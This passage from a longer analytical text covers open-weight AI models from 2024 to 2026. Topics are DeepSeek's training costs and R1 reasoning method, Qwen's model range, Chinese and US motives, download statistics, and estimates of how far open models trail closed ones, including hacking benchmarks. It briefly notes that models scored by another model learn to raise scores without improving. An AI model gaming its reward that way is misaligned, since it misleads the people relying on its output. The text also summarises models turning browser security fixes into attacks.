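If a few experts get most of the work during training, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing the eight. After each training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

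DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments. Counting only the active parameters, the rule of six operations per parameter per fragment gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 9% of the training compute of the largest Llama 3.1. The design reduces computation but not memory, because the model may use any of its experts for the next fragment. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek's sample instructions for running R1, a model of the same size, use 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Renting those at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year, so the free download is of limited use to anyone who can't pay for the hardware.

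The price of $2 per H800 chip-hour comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which made the company famous for its low costs. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's leading chip with slower links between chips, made for China to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million hours, or $5.576 million. The main training took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

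DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, and developing models requires chips for much longer than one successful run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. The 5,000 hours of post-training also relied on other work, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-series model.

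Many readers took the figure for more than it was. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives R1's training cost as under $6 million and compares it with the $5–10 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected for a training run in 2025 or 2026. He concludes that DeepSeek did the job for about a thousandth of the cost. But R1 matched OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and Amodei was forecasting the price of much larger models that did not yet exist. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei said in January 2025 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That makes V3 several times cheaper, which is impressive enough. (Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so he had some reason to play DeepSeek's achievement down.)

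The omitted costs matter more than the quoted one to anyone hoping to become an independent developer. They would also have to pay for failed experiments, except where DeepSeek had already published what it learned from its own.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI hid most of those steps from users and did not publish its training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for o1.

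Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they did it. They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from V3 as it was before post-training. They gave it no human-written examples of reasoning, only questions with answers that a program could check. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each one by comparing the final result with the known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
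3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others. This "advantage" is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that keep any one update from changing the model too much.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that the only reward is 1 for each correct answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the expected reward with a second model about as large as the first. Comparing answers within a group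 makes the second model unnecessary.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although nobody had shown it how to do either. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, added a reward for staying in one language, and later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which had nothing to do with reasoning.

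The method works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had to use another model to score the answers, and a model trained this way tends to get higher scores without getting better at the task. DeepSeek limited this problem by using these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Soon after the release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add such material deliberately. They also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have learned from o1 because Alibaba released it a month before o1 came out. After this training, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The method can therefore produce reasoning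 without training on o1's outputs, but the experiment does not show how much V3 benefited from OpenAI's models.

### Why the method mattered as well as the weights

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. Unlike Meta's licence for Llama, the MIT licence does not restrict companies with many users or set rules for naming models trained on R1's outputs.

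DeepSeek also published six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, all fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples used for R1. Gudibande and colleagues had found in 2023 that imitating a stronger model mostly transferred its style. DeepSeek's smaller models gained more than style, at least in mathematics. One with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The fine-tuning had taught it a way of working through problems but had not given it the knowledge of a much larger model.

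Distillation also worked better for small models than applying reinforcement learning to them directly. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method used for R1-Zero. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%.

The published method was most useful to developers who already had a large model of their own. Early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gave no meaningful improvement, although the specialised Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. Guo and colleagues also described two failed approaches that other laboratories could skip or try to fix: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible steps as the Go program AlphaGo had searched through moves.

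A well-funded adapter could also use the method, because DeepSeek had published V3 as it was before post-training. In the revised paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning that model into R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's training run. This figure again left out staff and failed experiments. DeepSeek had published the code for running R1 but not for training it. Still, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect with about $30 of computing time, in a very small model that solved number puzzles.

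Bostrom's argument that openness tightens a race applies directly to the R1 paper, which helped other developers build their own reasoning models. It is unclear how much the paper sped them up, because the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1 and described a similar method. As with GPT-2, other developers would probably have had the idea soon anyway.

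### Qwen's many sizes

While DeepSeek is known for a few very large models, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, released Qwen models for almost any hardware. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, came in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with eight sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and support for 119 languages and dialects. All of the Qwen3 models and most of the Qwen2.5 ones have the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Including compressed and specialised versions, the Qwen3 family grew to 66 models.

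Qwen's range of model sizes suits developers who adapt open models. A company can try an idea on a model that needs little more than a gigabyte of memory, then move to a larger one that works with the same tools. It can usually find a size that fits its chips, and frequent updates give it little reason to switch to another model family. DeepSeek itself built most of its distilled models on Qwen.

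Meta lost ground over the same period. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month that Qwen3 came out, and the reception was disappointing. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million.

### Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the other Chinese developers

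In July 2025 two more Chinese companies released large open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, released GLM-4.5. By then, enough Chinese companies were releasing near-frontier weights that the supply would have continued if any one of them had stopped.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Active per fragment | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Licence |
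|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB | MIT |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 118 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 178 GB | MIT |

Moonshot made a small change to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2".

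All four are mixtures of experts, and Kimi K2 follows DeepSeek-V3's design closely. Moonshot increased the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and trained its own weights on 15.5 trillion word fragments. Two years earlier, 01.AI had also trained its own weights using another company's architecture, Llama, but Moonshot took its design from another Chinese company.

More Chinese developers released open-weight models in 2025. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models at the end of June, and the phone maker Xiaomi released a 309-billion-parameter model in December. Alibaba, which owns Qwen, had disclosed a stake of about 36% in Moonshot, one of Qwen's main rivals, so the Chinese developers were not all fully separate.

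### What download counts measure

Two studies measured the shift to China using Hugging Face data, but they counted downloads differently. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and counted every request for a model's files, except for some extreme values filtered out of the older data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, and counted at most one download per user per day. Its analysis of recent use included only models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

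| | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026 | 17.1% of downloads |
| United States | 723 million by March 2026 | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 325 million by September 2025 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | 128 million by January 2026 | 9.6% |

Both studies put China ahead of the United States, but they differ on which Chinese developer is more popular. Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek in one and has half of DeepSeek's share in the other. Repeated automatic downloads are probably part of the reason. Programmers often use a small model to check that their software works, and their systems may download it again for every test. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests kept downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone used. Qwen has many small models suited to such tests. Another reason may be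 repackaging. If someone compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, the second study's ranking seems to credit the uploader. One group that does this, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of recent downloads, more than any company.

Most downloads are also weak evidence of who has near-frontier AI, because they are of small models. Longpre and colleagues calculated that half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with at most 406 million parameters, less than a thousandth of R1's size. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand tracked, about three quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 had 108 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 24.8 million for R1.

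Download counts can also understate use, since a cloud company may download R1 once and serve it to a million customers. To measure actual use, Lambert and Brand looked at OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Among the ten open models that processed the most text there each month, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter unreliable because it has a limited user base and attracts people looking for models they can't easily reach elsewhere.

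Counting derivatives, the modified models that people upload, comes closer to counting the people who adapt models. Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the original model, and excluded those with five or fewer downloads and those only converted for use on a home computer. By this count, China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69%. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had added to the choice of strong Chinese models, but most people who adapted models still relied on one company.

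None of these figures measures the number of independent developers. The study reports 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models but lists only 13 Chinese organisations that release language models, and several of them were not near the frontier.

### Why Chinese firms gave their models away

A developer that trails the leader has less to lose from publishing. Few foreign customers would have paid an unknown Chinese company for a closed model when they could buy access to OpenAI's, but many would try a free one. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model protects a company only temporarily, since others catch up anyway, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He said that the company lost little by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work. Sutskever had given recruitment as a reason for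 openness at OpenAI in 2016.

Open weights also helped ease foreign customers' distrust. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and other governments banned it from official devices. But someone who runs R1 on their own machines sends no data to China. Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud service the day before the Italian order. A model's training may still have given it political biases or faults that are hard to detect.

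A shortage of chips was a third reason. Liang said in the same interview that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In February 2025, after R1 became popular worldwide, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their API accounts because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A company that cannot serve all its customers gives up little revenue by letting others run its model on their own chips.

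Alibaba's motives were closer to Meta's. It sells cloud computing, and in February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. People who adapt Qwen need computers to run it on, and some will rent them from Alibaba.

Most of these reasons depend on circumstances. If a Chinese company took the lead, or got enough chips to serve the whole world, it would have more to gain from keeping its best model closed. Some openness would still help with recruitment, but publishing papers and smaller models might be enough.

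### What the Chinese state contributed

The Chinese government supported open AI development but is not known to have ordered companies to publish weights. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention open source. In an August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

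Much of the money came from cities. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that 17 city governments had promised start-ups vouchers for computing time, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000. At the price DeepSeek assumed for computing time, $280,000 would have paid for almost all of the training that turned V3 into R1, but only about a twentieth of V3's own training run. State-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also invested directly, putting more than a billion yuan into Zhipu in March 2025.

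High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's work, so the company is a poor example of state support. Officials took an interest after it had succeeded. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping a month later. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with those chips forced the company back to Nvidia's and delayed the release.

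### The American response

Chinese success changed the debate in the United States. In 2024 NTIA had asked whether open weights were too dangerous to allow, but in July 2025 the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* called for more of them. It argued that start-ups could use open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments could use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and that researchers needed them. It also said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards, and that they should reflect American values.

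The plan proposed modest measures to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power without long contracts, give researchers more access to private companies' resources, and help small businesses adopt open models. It let each developer decide whether to publish its models, and it offered no money for training a large open model.

Less than two weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in an online question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not everyone there agreed and that open source wasn't the top priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes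 of memory, while the smaller one runs on a good laptop.

OpenAI said it released gpt-oss to help organisations that could not afford closed models or had to keep their data in-house, especially in poorer countries. It also said it wanted people to build on AI made in the United States and based on "democratic values". It did not publish the training data and, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not publish a method that others could follow. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. The release of gpt-oss therefore let OpenAI compete with the Chinese models for users while giving up little of its lead.

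OpenAI's gpt-oss attracted users. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After a week, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as that model, and after six months it had 20 times as many, which suggests that curiosity about OpenAI's return to open models does not fully explain its popularity. The release gave people who run or adapt open models an American alternative, but it did not increase the number of independent developers able to train such models, because OpenAI already could. The other new American entrants, Nvidia, IBM, the Allen Institute for AI and a few smaller developers, had about 56 million downloads between them by March 2026, far fewer than Qwen.

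## How far open models trailed the frontier, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2025 anyone could download a strong Chinese model, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stronger closed models. The difference can be expressed as a lag, which is how long open models take to match a closed one, or as a gap, which is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score on a given day.

The lag in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions. Suppose closed models gain one point a month on some test, and open models reach each score six months later. The gap is six points. If closed models then speed up to three points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to twelve points. Someone could truthfully report that open models were catching up, going by the lag, or that they had fallen twice as far behind, going by the gap.

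### Why eight points can mean four months or six

In 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed the frontier by about a year. Its later estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months) and 7 ECI points since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

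These figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 estimate did not use the ECI. For the October estimate, Epoch measured the lag at each score level and averaged over the levels, while for the May estimate it measured the lag on each day and averaged over the days. The lag also varied widely around the October average. For seven weeks in 2024, Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that open models were falling further behind.

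The two halves of the May estimate also seem to contradict each other. On Epoch's figures the frontier had been rising by 14 to 15 ECI points a year. At that pace 8 points take more than six months, not four. The explanation lies in how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI.
2. It draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's ECI from each sample, to see how much the scores depend on which results it happens to have.
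3. It counts the open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.
4. The lag is the number of days since a leader that the open model had matched was last at the frontier.

The 5% rule is lenient because it can count an open model as equal to a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher ECI, the lag grew to six months, close to what the 8 points imply.

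Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on such choices. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 beat a model that was eight and a half months old, but its lag under the stricter version of Epoch's rule was only about five months, because GPT-5's score was still near the frontier until Gemini 3 Pro came out. If K2.6 also beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples, its lag under the generous rule was shorter still. The eight-and-a-half-month figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how old a closed model it could replace with K2.6, and the five-month figure to someone asking how long ago the frontier passed K2.6.

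### Hacking tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in this area. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

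The low end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The high end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI has only a few of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders.

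Like all such estimates, AISI's covers only closed models that open models have already matched, in this case models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. No open model it tested had matched them by July, and the lag behind them can't be measured until one does.

In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on a version of the ECI for hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show that the lag had grown since July. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes,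 at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

### Public and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI found that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The hacking finding agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

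The individual scores, in per cent, vary much more than that summary suggests:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
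| ExploitBench (writing attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up in mathematics and science, but every model is so close to full marks on these tests that they are of little use for comparing models. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so no developer could train a model on its questions. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even that of the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

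A larger comparison in 2026, covering 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. It measured how long open models took to pass a given score after a closed model first did. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The lag is likely longer on private benchmarks partly because developers tune their models to well-known tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. It may also be longer because testers, to keep private questions from a model's developer, often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them slightly badly.

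Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 was far behind on it too. Public tests also tend to be older and easier, and once every model does well on a test, its scores no longer reflect the remaining differences between models. The four-month lag is therefore best read as applying to the kinds of task that open developers can practise. On unfamiliar work, the lag may be closer to eight months.

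### A gap that reopens with each new method

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against drawing a single trend line. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead by finding a new way to make models more capable. Other developers then work out what it did, copy it and close the gap.

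In the first era, developers trained ever larger models. In 2023 Llama 2 scored 39.9 on the firm's combined measure and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and open models did not close the gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The second era began that September, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models with a preview of o1. DeepSeek matched it 8.5 months later with an updated R1. The third era is that of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Cloutier and colleagues date it from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which Kimi K2.6 passed 4.8 months later. They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

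Cloutier and colleagues compare only three eras, and the lags they report may depend on which starting models they chose. GLM-5.2, for instance, took six months to pass GPT-5.2, the other leading closed model at the start of the third era. They also measure only the time open models took to reach the first model of each era. Leading closed developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the second era and every 51 days in the third. At those rates, about two newer closed models came out while DeepSeek was catching up with o1, and about three while Moonshot was catching up with Opus 4.5. Counted in model releases rather than months, open developers were no closer to the frontier in the third era than in the second.

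### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the strongest evidence yet that open models had caught up. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and was too large for most organisations to run. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, released in June, on Cloutier and colleagues' four tests for agents, which cover programming, web research and customer service. By that measure, open models trailed the frontier by about a month.

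Even so, they wrote that SemiAnalysis's own staff preferred Fable for daily work. They gave two reasons: Anthropic had built better products around its model, and developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark. The first has little to do with the weights, but the second means K3's score may overstate what it can do. AISI planned to run its hacking tests on K3 once the weights were released.

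K3's successor looked less impressive on a broader measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then the leading open-weight model, had 47 points on the index, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models somewhat, for example by adding a test of how often a model makes things up, so the scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. Even so, the gap largely undercuts the impression that K3 had caught up with the frontier.

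### Was the lag growing towards nine months?

The same article warned that Chinese models could fall behind by "up to nine months", but named no source for that figure. It started from an estimate made in September by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models lagged by three to six months. It also cited Epoch for a gap of six to seven months in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's finding was only about hacking and compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

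The news behind the article came from a Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The report describes delays, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, but doesn't give a figure for the lag either. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November, but now might not release it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027.

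The nine-month figure was already circulating as a political claim. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". The piece puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. So the claim that the lag was heading for nine months was a forecast, and nobody had measured a lag that long.

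The forecast is plausible, though, because delayed releases lengthen the lag. Suppose a single company supplies the best open model, and each release arrives four months behind the frontier. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With releases six months apart, it averages seven months and peaks at ten. With releases twelve months apart, it averages ten months and peaks at sixteen. In practice several companies take turns releasing the best open model, which keeps the lag shorter. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.4 in November by improving an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The lag would grow most if all the large Chinese developers slowed down at the same time.

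### What keeps followers close

Open developers stayed within a year of the frontier, which is surprising given how much less computing power they have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. 80,000 Hours puts the United States' computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's.

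Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro in 2026. That is less than half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, the largest open model of 2024. Open developers had kept up with the frontier while using far less computation.

Open-model developers narrowed the gap partly with better designs of their own, such as DeepSeek's, and partly by learning from the leaders. Epoch AI points out that an idea narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both can use it, a company with ten times the computing power keeps that advantage.

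Published research often doesn't help followers catch up, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers too. Knowing that something works helps them more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Z.ai and MiniMax also use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves.

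Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned to China from the United States, but he is not typical. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories are much smaller (DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025) and pay less. Qian puts their salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones, while Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. On either estimate, hiring probably helps the leaders more.

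Epoch considers distillation the best explanation for how followers keep up. They benefit because the leader has already paid to develop the stronger model. DeepSeek's small R1 models showed that distillation can transfer a way of reasoning, and it doesn't take much data. About 4 billion word fragments are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computation, which would cover much of a tenfold difference in computation but not all of it. Distillation also has a limit, since a developer that relies on it always needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

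### The dispute over distillation

How much the Chinese companies distilled is disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. In July Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from architectural changes, not distillation.

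The accusers have an interest in the matter, since they compete with these companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep as large a lead over China as possible. But Reuters's sources were close to the Chinese side, and they support at least part of the accusation. One said Moonshot found it increasingly hard to get training data out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it turned to Google's and Meta's. Another said better defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. Moonshot's denial could still be true of K3, since an architecture can bring real gains in a model that was also trained on Claude's answers. The delays are better evidence of how much distillation mattered, because a company that did not need it would not have slowed down when it became harder.

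### Limits on chips and rented computers

The other obstacle was access to computing power. The United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such rentals above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips, so a training run of that size would exceed the threshold. Data centres that were already renting out such capacity have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

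In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two obstacles to affect training differently. ("SI", for superintelligence, is this US government broadcaster's term for AI.) He expects defences against distillation to slow post-training first, and with it the updates companies release between their main models. Limits on renting computing power overseas would do more harm to the initial training of a new flagship. These effects may be becoming less distinct, though. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers have to follow that shift, a shortage of chips will slow their updates too.

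The rule affects some developers more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. Triolo called 2027 the critical year for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but says Chinese developers might end up less vulnerable to foreign controls.

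### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Closed developers usually have a model for some time before they release it, and they never release some models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5.

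For people who download weights, the published lag is a lower bound on how far they trail the closed developer, because the developer has its model before releasing it. If an open model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release, and the closed developer had already had its model for 114 days, downloaders get the capability almost eight months after the developer did. The company that trained the open model is not quite as far behind, because it also has its model before release. Z.ai's decision to test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights lengthened the wait for everyone except Z.ai and its testing partners.

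The hidden months matter more the faster AI improves. If capability doubles every four months, adding the 114 days to a lag of four months raises the leader's advantage from a factor of two to almost four. A developer can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and Epoch expects this advantage to become much larger in the next few years. Followers can't distil a model they can't access, so a leader that kept its best systems to itself would cut off the help Epoch considers most useful to them. The published lag might then hardly change, since it would be measured only against the models the leader still sold.

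## Who gained capability from the releases, and what limited them

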